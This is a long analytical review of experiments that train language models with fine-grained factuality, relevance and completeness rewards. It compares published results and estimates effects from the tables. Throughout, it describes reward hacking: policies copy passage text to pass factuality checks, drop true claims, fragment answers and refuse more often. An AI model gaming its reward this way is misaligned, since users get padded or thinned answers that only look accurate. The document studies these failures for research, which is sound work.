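In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the trained policy was asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis. It gave a short history of the team beginning with its foundation in 1936, and copied a sentence from a supplied passage saying that the team stayed in the Los Angeles area "until 1994, when they moved to St. Louis". Another supplied passage dates the move to 1995, but the answer doesn't address the conflict. A factuality model that compares sentences with passages is unlikely to reject the copied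 sentence, because it has direct support. ChatGPT, given one example of the task, answered in a single sentence with the date 1995. Wu and colleagues considered ChatGPT's answers mostly factual but short of background, a judgment that reflects the style of ASQA as much as any general standard of quality.

The factuality model may also miss false background more often than false answers. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in direct answers, and the model caught more than 80% of those. If it caught about 72% of false sentences overall, as estimated above, it probably caught fewer than half of the errors elsewhere. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded figures, but it suggests that a policy could lower its risk of a penalty by giving background instead of a direct answer.

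### Results against ordinary RLHF

Wu and colleagues compared four models on the test questions. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is the starting policy, trained on 1,000 written answers, and SFT-Full was trained on written answers to all the training questions. The other two were trained from SFT with RLHF, one using the overall preference model and the other using the three fine-grained reward models. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the human-written one.

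| Model | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT-Full | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Fine-grained training raised factuality by almost 7 points but did not change relevance, with nearly half of the sub-sentences still failing. Preference RLHF raised factuality by about half as much and lowered relevance. But the scores in the first three columns come from the same reward models that were used to train the fine-grained policy. Some of its lead could come from learning to write what those models score highly, whereas the preference-trained policy was not trained with them. The two policies have nearly the same ROUGE scores, which do not depend on the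 reward models.

The human judgements are better evidence. On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in those of any other model, and fewer relevance errors than in those of the SFT and preference RLHF models. The annotators used the original labelling rules, so they again didn't check whether irrelevant statements were true. A policy that moved its false statements into irrelevant background would have lowered its factual error rate and worsened only its relevance.

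On completeness, the annotators preferred the fine-grained policy to preference RLHF in 39 comparisons (19.5%) and preferred the latter in 19 (9.5%), with ties in the other 71%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The result against SFT-Full, 22% wins to 17% losses, is much less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

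The judgement of overall quality was closer. Annotators rated the fine-grained policy better in 30.5% of cases (61) and worse in 24.5% (49), a difference that chance could also easily produce. So the experiment gives good evidence that separate rewards improved completeness, but fairly weak evidence that people preferred the answers as a whole. The overall judgement matters because a person can object to padding or awkward copying that the separate error counts miss.

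Later work hasn't settled whether this kind of training gives reliable gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five newer methods of training for factuality and could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

### Whether more accurate reward models train better policies

A more accurate reward model may not fix the errors above. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues at Meta) reported that the most accurate reward models didn't train the best policies on QA-Feedback.

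Chen, Zhu and colleagues saved Longformer reward models at different points in training, with accuracies ranging from 0.64 to 0.77 for factuality, 0.49 to 0.69 for relevance and 0.44 to 0.70 for completeness. They used these reward models to train T5 models of three sizes with PPO, then scored the resulting policies with separate reward models whose accuracies match those Wu and colleagues reported. For every size of T5 and all three kinds of reward, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

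The paper's evidence that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies is weaker than its title suggests. It presents the policy scores only as smoothed surface plots, so it is hard to judge how much better those policies did, and its listed settings include a single random seed. It also picks out the best-performing policies from many runs, and when scores are noisy, the best run can easily come from a moderately accurate reward model by luck.

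There is also reason to doubt the scoring, because each judge was wrong on roughly a quarter to a third of cases. T5-small, the smallest policy, reaches a factuality score of at least 0.97 in the plot, far above the 0.816 that Wu and colleagues report for the much larger T5-large. The smaller model is unlikely to have become so much more truthful. Some of the policies may instead have learned to write the kind of sentence that these judges pass, in which case the study partly measures which reward models best train policies to do this.

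The more modest claim that accuracy alone doesn't make a good reward model has better support. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. This is because the size of the policy's updates depends partly on how spread out the scores are, which they call reward variance, and accuracy measures only the ranking.

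The experiment tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. One reward model was made perfectly accurate but unhelpful for training by keeping the true ranking and squeezing the scores together, which gave a variance of 0.111. A learned reward model with a variance of 0.630 ranked only 66% of the policy's own answers correctly, yet it raised the true reward faster than the perfectly accurate one. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall because of reward hacking, so a less accurate reward model that looks better in a short run can do more damage if training continues.

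This only partly explains the results of Chen, Zhu and colleagues. Their best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but their best model for factuality gave less variable rewards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also measured variation over the course of training, while Razin and colleagues measured it across answers to the same prompt.

Razin and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. Training with reward models that were accurate on those answers but inaccurate on the policy's own worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on the starting policy's answers, so the reward models were well matched to that policy at first. The match may get worse as training changes how the policy writes, and the reported accuracies don't show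 by how much.

Newer studies, with larger models and other tasks, also find that a reward model's standard accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper on imperfect rewards, weights ranking mistakes by how much harm they do in training. This usually predicts the final policy's performance better than standard accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *R-Align*, another 2026 paper, studies reward models that write out their reasons. How often these models chose the right answer barely predicted the performance of the policies they trained, but a score that also required sound reasons was a much better predictor.

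A weak reward model can still cause problems. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on training reasoning models, trained the same policy with reward models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best results on a test of general chat quality. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but answer length stayed much steadier with the largest.

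## What happened when one reward was removed or reweighted

The three fine-grained reward models were wrong in 22% to 30% of cases, but they still changed the policy's answers substantially. To see what each reward contributed, Wu and colleagues trained the policy again with one of the three left out, and then with different weights on relevance. In this experiment, the factuality reward made answers longer and the relevance reward made them shorter. One might expect a factuality reward to shorten answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to be wrong.

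### Leaving out one reward at a time

The scores below come from the 500 development questions. Relevance and factuality are again the shares of sub-sentences and sentences that passed.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT, the starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
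| Factuality and completeness | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| Relevance and completeness | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| Relevance and factuality | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

Wu and colleagues don't give the unit of length, but it is almost certainly tokens, because they limited answers to 200 tokens and 179 English words would normally exceed that limit.

Leaving out the relevance reward had the largest effect. Answers became 76% longer, and Wu and colleagues found that the policy was copying a lot of text from the passages. Three quarters of the sub-sentences failed the relevance check. ROUGE fell by almost 6 points, as we'd expect when answers this long are compared with human-written ones of about 65 words. The 200-token limit probably cut many answers short. For the average to reach 179 tokens, more than half must have run past 150, so the effect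 might have been larger without the limit.

The share of sentences that passed as factual fell from 82.5% to 77.1% in the same run, so factuality doesn't simply rise with length. But the policy receives the sum of the sentence scores, not their average, so if sentences were about equally long in both runs, the total factuality reward was almost 50% higher without the relevance reward. The 77.1% is less reliable than the other figures in its column, because the factuality model wasn't trained on sentences marked only as irrelevant, and this policy wrote a lot of them.

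Removing a relevance reward doesn't always have a visible effect. Amatya and colleagues trained a model on the reward designed by Chen and colleagues at Meta, once without its relevance term and once with it, and the two runs behaved alike. But their first run had only a tenth of the published amount of training and its reward stayed flat, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the term does when training works. Chen and colleagues suspected reward hacking in their own ablation, where some facts in the answers had become less relevant.

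Without the factuality reward, answers shrank to an average of 78 tokens. Wu and colleagues observed that the policy tended to answer the question directly, without using the passages, which caused many hallucinations. Only 64% of its sentences passed as factual, a lower share than before any reinforcement learning. Part of the drop could come from losing background sentences that were safe to copy, which would lower the share of true sentences without adding false ones. But this can't explain the whole drop, because the answers contained more failing text despite being shorter. Multiplying the average length by the share of sentences that failed, which again assumes that sentences are about equally long, gives about 28 tokens of failing text per answer, compared with 26 for the starting policy and 18 for the policy trained with all three rewards.

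Removing the completeness reward had the smallest effect. Answers became 8 tokens shorter, and Wu and colleagues describe them as concise and factual but missing some relevant information. The completeness score still fell by more than half, from 0.266 to 0.123, so the reward affected the answers even though it is given only at the last token.

As the last two rows of the table show, the policy trained on relevance and completeness gave less complete answers than the starting policy (−0.177 against 0.065), while the policy trained on relevance and factuality, with no reward for completeness, gave more complete ones (0.123). Alongside the relevance reward, then, the factuality reward did more for completeness than the completeness reward did. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Wu and colleagues say that relevance, which pushes towards concise answers, competes with completeness,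 which pushes towards longer ones. The ablation suggests that the factuality reward counteracted the relevance reward more strongly than the completeness reward did.

### The Costa Concordia answers

Wu and colleagues show how each of the four trained policies answered a question about the cost of raising the Costa Concordia, the cruise ship that overturned off Tuscany in 2012. One supplied passage gives the disaster's total cost as about $2 billion, including compensation for victims and the cost of refloating, towing and scrapping the ship. It has no separate figure for raising the ship. The other passage is mostly about a sister ship, the Costa Pacifica.

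With all three rewards, the policy identified the ship, described the accident in one sentence, and gave the $2 billion total with a list of what it covers. A careful reader can work out from the list that raising the ship cost less than $2 billion.

Without the relevance reward, the policy started with the accident, went through the salvage stage by stage up to the scrapping in 2017, and gave the total cost twice. Wu and colleagues comment that this answer is repetitive and has too much irrelevant information. It does repeat itself, but I would not call all of the rest irrelevant. The sentences about setting the ship upright and refloating it describe how it was raised, which is arguably closer to the question than the accident is.

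Without the factuality reward, the policy wrote a single sentence, which put the cost of raising the ship at $2 billion. The passage gives that figure for something else. This answer is the most direct of the four, and nothing in it shows the reader that it is wrong.

Without the completeness reward, the policy copied the opening of the passage on the Costa Pacifica and substituted the Costa Concordia's name. The answer therefore says the Concordia was handed over to its owners in May 2009, although the same passage says the Concordia was launched in 2006. The answer then gives the total cost, again with the list. Wu and colleagues comment only that it lacks the background about the disaster.

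Copying can produce a false sentence in which nearly every word comes from a source. A factuality model that relies on matching wording could easily rate it as factual, though the paper gives no score for this example. Wu and colleagues picked the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common any of these errors were.

### Changing the weight on relevance

Wu and colleagues used a grid search to choose the weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. They fixed factuality at 0.5, trained with different combinations of values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, and chose the combination that balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training. Relevance barely rose, from 51.4% to 51.6% on the development questions. The choice depended entirely on the reward models' scores, so the search didn't check whether people liked the answers.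 Because the range included zero for both relevance and completeness, the search may have covered training on factuality alone. That would be the cleanest test of the factuality reward, but the paper reports no such run.

Wu and colleagues then kept the other two weights where they were and changed only the weight on relevance. These results are from the 948 test questions:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
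| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

Raising the relevance reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a quarter and made them less complete than the starting policy's, which scored −0.053 for completeness on these questions. Lowering the weight to 0.2 lengthened answers by 11%. They grew much more, to 179 tokens, when the relevance reward was removed, so even a small relevance weight seems to have prevented most of the copying. When Wu and colleagues read the answers to 30 random questions, 24 fitted the overall pattern, in which the short answers were more relevant, the long ones were the most factual and complete, and the medium ones fell in between.

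The relevance reward penalises background information from the passages, so giving it more weight leads to shorter, more direct answers that are less complete and contain more factual errors. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between types of error.

One example is a question about when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. At a weight of 0.4, the answer has three sentences, copied almost word for word from a passage, about secret French shipments in 1775, the alliance of 1778, and later help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. At 0.3, the policy adds one sentence to the same three, saying that Britain declared war on France in March 1778 after France had recognised American independence. At 0.2, the added sentence also names the two treaties involved. The policy keeps the sentence about Spain and the Dutch at every weight but leaves out Britain's declaration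 of war at 0.4, although the declaration is much closer to what the question asked.

Punctuation is a likely reason. The relevance model scores each segment between commas separately. The sentence about the declaration of war has five segments, one of which is just the year 1778, and the sentence about Spain and the Dutch has three. If the model classifies both sentences as background, the one with more segments lowers the total reward more.

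Factuality rose from 76.0% to 86.0% as answers got longer, but much of this may be dilution. By the same rough multiplication as before, each answer contained about 18 tokens of text that failed the factuality check at a weight of 0.4, 18 at 0.3 and 15 at 0.2. Between the short and medium answers, the percentage rose because there was more passing text, while the amount of failing text hardly changed. The policy trained with all three rewards, however, had about a third less failing text than the starting policy, so it did become more accurate, if we trust the factuality model.

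By the same calculation, the text that passed as relevant comes to between 45 and 56 tokens per answer across all eight rows of the two tables, while the average answer length ranges from 75 to 179 tokens. This estimate depends on sub-sentences being about equally long, and it could be off by a fair amount. Still, it suggests that the policies wrote roughly the same amount of relevant text under every set of rewards and differed mainly in how much other text they added.

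### Why the factuality reward lengthened the answers

At the start of training, 73.5% of the policy's sentences passed as factual. With +1 for a pass, −1 for a fail and a weight of 0.5, an average sentence earned

$$0.5 \times (2 \times 0.735 - 1) = +0.235$$

For relevance, the starting pass rate was 51.4% and the weight 0.3, so an average sub-sentence earned only

$$0.3 \times (2 \times 0.514 - 1) \approx +0.008$$

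Under a summed reward, another average sentence was therefore clearly worth adding for factuality and made almost no difference for relevance.

But these averages don't explain why the relevance reward shortened answers, since +0.008 stays positive at any weight. The explanation depends on how the additional text in longer answers scored, and that text is mostly background. We can estimate its scores from the weight sweep. If the medium answers were the short ones with text added, as in the French example, then about 99% of the added text passed as factual and only about 12% as relevant.

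With those figures, a copied background sentence earns almost exactly +0.5 for factuality, and each of its sub-sentences loses 0.76 times the relevance weight. The total depends on how many sub-sentences there are:

| Relevance weight | One sub-sentence | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.41 | −0.72 |
| 0.3 | +0.27 | +0.04 | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| 0.2 | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.11 |

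Each reduction in the relevance weight makes one more kind of background sentence worth copying. This explanation is consistent with the lengths in the sweep, but they aren't an independent test of it, because the 99% and 12% figures came from the same runs. The explanation also leaves out the completeness reward and the KL penalty.

Copying makes the 99% possible, because a copied sentence matches the passage that the factuality model checks it against. A direct answer is riskier, because the policy has to pick the right fact and connect it to the question, which it failed to do with the $2 billion. For this policy, copying background from the passages was the easiest way to raise the factuality reward.

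The completeness reward also favoured copying, but it was probably the smaller influence. The starting policy's completeness scores are close to zero, which suggests that the reported values are the rescaled ones used in training. If so, the rise in the completeness score from 0.266 to 0.742 without the relevance reward added only about 0.14 to the total reward for a whole answer, while factuality alone added 0.27 for an average sentence in that run.

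Some related evidence comes from a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained it on questions that included some from ASQA. They rewarded it for covering the key facts and for citing passages that supported each sentence, but had no relevance reward. They noticed that its answers became more extractive, sticking more closely to the wording of the passages.

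The effects on length were small. On the ASQA questions, answers averaged 51 tokens with all the rewards and 56 with either the key-facts reward or the citation rewards alone. On the other two datasets, training on the citation rewards alone changed the average by little more than a token. So this study supports the claim about copying better than the claim about length. However, these runs are not closely comparable to PPO training, because they used rejection sampling (fine-tuning the model on its own highest-scoring answers) and limited ASQA answers to five sentences.

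### How the rewards moved during training

Wu and colleagues also plotted the three rewards during training. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Factuality rose throughout. Their batch sizes imply a run of roughly 1,250 steps, so relevance began to decline about a fifth of the way through. They interpret the curves as a competition between relevance and completeness that settles into a balance.

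The curves are rescaled to a common range, so they show the direction of each change but not its size. The ablation table gives the endpoints. Relevance rose in the early phase but finished at 51.6%, almost exactly where it had started.

The policy probably learned to cut background first and to copy it later. Cutting should be easy to learn, since each sub-sentence gets its relevance score within a few tokens. Completeness may have recovered later because the value model needed time to learn to predict the completeness score, or because the policy started copying to earn the factuality reward, which made its answers more complete as a side effect. The ablation partly supports the second explanation. Without any completeness reward, the completeness score still rose by 0.058, a bit more than a quarter of the rise with all three rewards. A plot of answer length against training steps would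 help check this account, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Copying and shortening, but no measure of fragmentation

Most of these scores have the same weakness as those in the comparison with ordinary RLHF, because they come from the reward models that trained the policies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used this dataset to compare ways of combining rewards. They also scored their policies with the reward models used in training, which they describe as only a proxy for the true reward. They therefore left one baseline out of their main comparison. It sampled many answers and kept the one that the reward models scored highest, so it did very well when the same models graded it.

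The lengths don't have this weakness, because counting tokens doesn't require a reward model. A score is also more trustworthy when its reward was left out of training, because training then didn't push the policy to exploit that reward model. The falls in relevance to 24.9% and in factuality to 64.0% are therefore better evidence than the gains elsewhere in the table. All the figures are averages over three runs, but the tables don't show how much the runs differed, so we can't tell whether small gaps, such as the one between 51.4% and 51.6%, are real.

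The results also come from one task and one small model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues extended the range of model sizes a little but did not add any tasks.

Wu and colleagues didn't report how many claims, sentences or sub-sentences the answers contained. A policy that split its sentences to collect more rewards would produce more segments per answer with fewer tokens in each, which average length doesn't show. The scoring method itself creates some of the fragments. The Costa Concordia answer from the policy trained with all three rewards has 3 sentences but 11 sub-sentences, including the single words "Tuscany" and "refloating". If all 11 passed the relevance model, they would earn 3.3, while the three sentences could earn at most 1.5 for factuality. A policy could exploit this by favouring sentences with many commas, but nobody has checked whether this one did. Copying may have limited fragmentation,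 because a copied sentence keeps the length and punctuation of its source.

The increase in length also depended on the model having passages to draw on. A model that answers from memory has no text that is almost certain to be judged factual, so the same reward could lead it to write less.

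## Answers with fewer claims

Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, trained two models with their all-or-nothing reward and counted the claims in the models' answers before and after training. The number of claims per answer fell on every test, by about a third to two thirds. The number of true claims lost along with the false ones depended heavily on how accurate the model had been before training.

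### Training on the all-or-nothing reward

Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with 140 steps of GRPO. They scored the long answers with the all-or-nothing reward, including its small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. The training also included short trivia and mathematics questions, which had a separate reward.

Some of the long questions came with a source. For these, the researchers selected 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens and had a language model write a question about each, such as a request to summarise the text or explain the effects of a decision.

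The policy had to answer the other long questions from memory. These started as trivia questions that MiMo-7B had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and a language model rewrote them as open-ended requests. In one example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon final became a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. The judge was given the documents that came with the original trivia question, but the policy wasn't.

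This set-up probably encouraged omission more than the reward formula alone would. In the published prompt, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to be extremely strict, to use no world knowledge, and to mark a sentence as unsupported unless it finds a clear excerpt. A policy answering from memory has no access to the documents, so it could lose the whole reward by including a true but less common detail that they don't mention.

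The table shows the runs in which the judge received only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In FACTS Grounding, each question comes with a document. In the other two tests, the model must answer from memory. LongFact consists of questions on many topics that require detailed answers, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

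| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share of claims supported | Answers with every claim supported | Supported claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 35.0% → 82.3% | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 32.0% → 43.0% | 19.7 → 14.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 1.0% → 21.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
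| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 47.1% → 82.4% | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 38.0% → 74.7% | 20.3 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 5.0% → 44.0% | 4.8 → 2.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the rewards during training, also judged the FACTS Grounding answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged the answers on the other two tests, so those results are more independent of the reward, but they cover only 100 questions each.

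### How many true claims disappeared

The last column, which Wang and colleagues don't report, is the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share supported. This gives the average number of supported claims per answer because they calculated the share over all the claims in a test, not separately for each answer.

On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's answers lost about 9.5 supported claims each and 1.9 unsupported ones. The cuts were still selective, since unsupported claims fell by about 80% and supported ones by a little under half. The answers lost more supported claims because nine in ten of the model's claims had been supported to begin with. MiMo-7B's answers on FACTS Grounding also lost more supported claims than unsupported ones, 6.2 compared with 1.8.

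MiMo-7B's biographies, by contrast, lost about ten claims each, and on average only 0.6 of those were supported. Most of the missing text was false, so a reader would have lost little.

An answer can make fewer claims without losing any true ones. If it has $T$ claims and precision $P$, it contains $PT$ supported claims and can shrink to that number by dropping only unsupported ones. By this measure, Qwen3-4B's average LongFact answer could shrink only from 22.6 claims to 20.3, while its average biography could shrink from 16.6 to 4.8.

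In one run, the number of supported claims rose even though the total fell. Wang and colleagues also trained versions that summarised their reasoning, with the judge checking the summary. With this training, the number of claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies halved to 8.0, but 75.7% of them were supported, so supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. This was the only rise among the 12 comparisons of a trained model with its starting point. The version judged only on its final answers had almost the same share of fully supported biographies (44.0% against 44.2%), but its supported claims fell to 2.7. I therefore take the rise as proof that a model can make fewer claims overall and more supported ones, but as weak evidence that summarising the reasoning causes this.

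Refusals explain some of the fall in the biography counts. The trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and a refusal contains no claims. If the average of 5.2 claims includes refusals, the other answers averaged about 7.4.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's verdicts are correct. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. In the cases where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Gemini's errors may differ, but if it also rejected many true claims, some of the "unsupported" claims that disappeared were true, and more true claims were lost than the table suggests.

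### A graded reward, and what the models learned first

Wang and colleagues also tried a graded reward, the share of claims supported, in place of the all-or-nothing score. It gave slightly higher accuracy per claim but little advantage in the share of entirely correct answers, particularly on FActScore. They discuss only accuracy, so it's unclear from this comparison whether the graded reward preserved more detail.

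The thresholds derived earlier suggest that a graded reward would reduce the number of claims on some tests and not on others. With this reward, the threshold for adding a claim is the answer's current precision. For Qwen3-4B, that was about 90% on LongFact, high enough to discourage most additions, but only 29% on biographies. Counting the claims in the biographies would therefore be a good way to test how the two rewards differ.

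MiMo-7B learned to avoid wrong answers before it learned to give more correct ones, which may help explain why omission is so common. On short trivia questions, its rate of wrong answers fell steeply during the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy began to climb only after the error rate levelled off. Over the whole run judged on final answers, wrong answers fell from 61.5% to 26.9%, while correct ones rose only from 36.5% to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns caution faster than it learns new knowledge or better reasoning.

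This is plausible because the update can only reinforce answers that the policy has already written. Almost any model can write a more cautious answer, but it may seldom write a correct answer to a question that is hard for it. Still, this curve comes from short answers, where a refusal earned a small reward of its own, so it doesn't show that long answers lose claims before they become more accurate.

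*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author, provides more direct evidence. It also used an all-or-nothing reward, and in some early runs DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began to write much shorter answers within a few training steps. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, so their final results probably show less shortening than the original reward would have caused.

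### Measuring which information is missing

*From Refuse to Richness* also measures how much of the important information an answer includes. Two language models each independently write a checklist for the question, using the source or reference text if there is one, and a third merges the lists. The final checklist marks each key point as required or optional.

An answer that covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points scores $0.8 \times r_c/r_t$. Optional points add up to 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point. An answer that covers four of five required points scores 0.64, and one that covers three scores 0.48.

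The results below are for the reward that checks only support, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. "Claims" here means factual sentences.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Coverage of the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 9.7 → 4.6 | 0.645 → 0.456 |
| DeepSeek 8B, FACTS Grounding | 16.4 → 7.6 | 0.652 → 0.469 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 23.9 → 20.3 | 0.268 → 0.289 |
| DeepSeek 8B, LongFact | 21.0 → 14.8 | 0.231 → 0.139 |

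On FACTS Grounding, both models' answers lost important content as well as detail. The drop was about the same as covering three of five required points instead of four. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B made 15% fewer claims but covered slightly more of the checklist, while the DeepSeek model lost coverage there too.

Qwen3-4B's LongFact answers shrank by half in the 2025 experiment, even though the reward penalized thin content. The judge may explain why the 2026 results differed. Half of the 2026 training prompts came without a document, and the judge could use its own knowledge for these. It was therefore less likely to reject a true claim just because a particular set of documents didn't mention it. The training questions also differed, so the judge may not be the main cause.

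*Only Say What You Know* describes a more lenient binary reward, which penalises an answer only when it contradicts the retrieved evidence. This should cause less omission, because claims that are missing from the evidence aren't penalised if they are true, but they wouldn't be penalised if they were false either.

The two studies report similar counts for the untrained Qwen3-4B (9.7 and 8.5 on FACTS Grounding, 23.9 and 22.6 on LongFact), which suggests that the 2025 "claims" may also be sentences. If so, a trained model could have put more facts into each sentence, in which case the number of facts would have fallen less than the number of claims.

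Coverage scores also depend on the judge. In another test, the models wrote biographies using a reference text they were given. Training reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 0.824 to 0.684 when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, but raised it from 0.360 to 0.527 when GPT-OSS-120B was. The two judges' scores agree much more closely on FACTS Grounding, where coverage also fell clearly for both trained models under GPT-OSS-120B.

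### Earlier training methods

The same tension appears in summarisation, where a model has to choose what to leave out. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded one-sentence summaries of BBC articles using a classifier that estimated whether the article entailed the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the article is. Each summary received one score at its last token, along with a KL penalty.

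With a weak penalty, the share of summaries that passed rose from 64% to 95%, and average length fell from 21.7 tokens to 17.7. With a stronger penalty, 83% passed and average length fell only to 20.1 tokens. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries. Two larger models with the same settings wrote summaries of nearly the same length as before.

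Roit and colleagues inspected 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary flipped during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one. For example, it changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

Human raters nevertheless preferred the shorter summaries. The share they rated as capturing the important information rose from 62% to 78%, as concise from 35% to 61%, and as faithful to the article from 27% to 57%. A likely reason is that the starting model had learned to invent details, and removing unsupported details often improves a summary. The model's training summaries were the articles' own opening sentences, which often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. An earlier study had found that only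 about 20% of these summaries followed from the rest of the text.

Later in 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts in answers written from memory (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*). They sampled several answers to each prompt, paired them, and used FActScore to find which answer in each pair had the larger share of correct facts. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely without sampling new answers during training.

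The number of facts in Llama-1's biographies fell from about 25.9 to 18.6, but correct facts rose from 13.8 to 14.8 while incorrect ones fell from 12.2 to 3.8. Correct facts also increased in Llama-2's biographies and in both models' answers to medical questions, though by as little as 0.1. Human raters confirmed that the share of correct facts had risen.

A second version of the method used the model's own confidence instead of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each fact into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest matching group became the fact's score. With this reward, the number of correct facts per biography fell to 10.6 for Llama-1 and from 12.2 to 11.3 for Llama-2. This reward gives low scores to true facts that the model is unsure of, so some loss is expected.

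Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, also ranked answers by the share of correct facts and trained with DPO, using the much larger Llama-2 70B. The effects of training on these factuality pairs alone show why answer length is a poor substitute for counting claims:

| Test | Change in length | Correct facts | Incorrect facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | −5% | 21.1 → 19.8 | 26.8 → 23.9 |
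| Alpaca Fact (general factual requests) | +23% | 16.7 → 17.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 |
| FAVA (knowledge questions from several sources) | +21% | 21.2 → 20.0 | 25.8 → 15.9 |

On the last two tests, the answers became more than a fifth longer while the total number of claims fell by at least a fifth, so length would be a misleading measure of detail here. The number of correct claims changed by no more than about 6% on any test, so this training removed far more false claims than true ones.

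These losses of true content are much smaller than those in the 2025 experiment with the all-or-nothing reward. One likely reason is that only 57% of the facts in Llama-1's biographies were correct before training, so the model could remove a lot of text without losing anything true. Another possible reason is that DPO, as used here, learns from a fixed set of the starting model's answers. Very short answers are probably rare in that set, whereas a model trained with GRPO can write slightly shorter answers at each step and get rewarded for them.

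The second explanation has little direct support. When Amatya and colleagues applied five factuality training methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, they found no clear difference between methods that sample new answers during training and those that don't. Before this training, the model's biographies had 12.0 supported claims on average. FLAME reduced this to 10.6, and three other methods reduced it to between 10.1 and 11.7. One of those three came from Chen and colleagues, who had reported a rise in supported claims.

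The fifth method, FAITH, produced biographies with only 0.4 supported claims on average. The model trained on short answers to factual questions and learned to reply to almost everything in a word or so. It still had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.

### When a shorter answer is right

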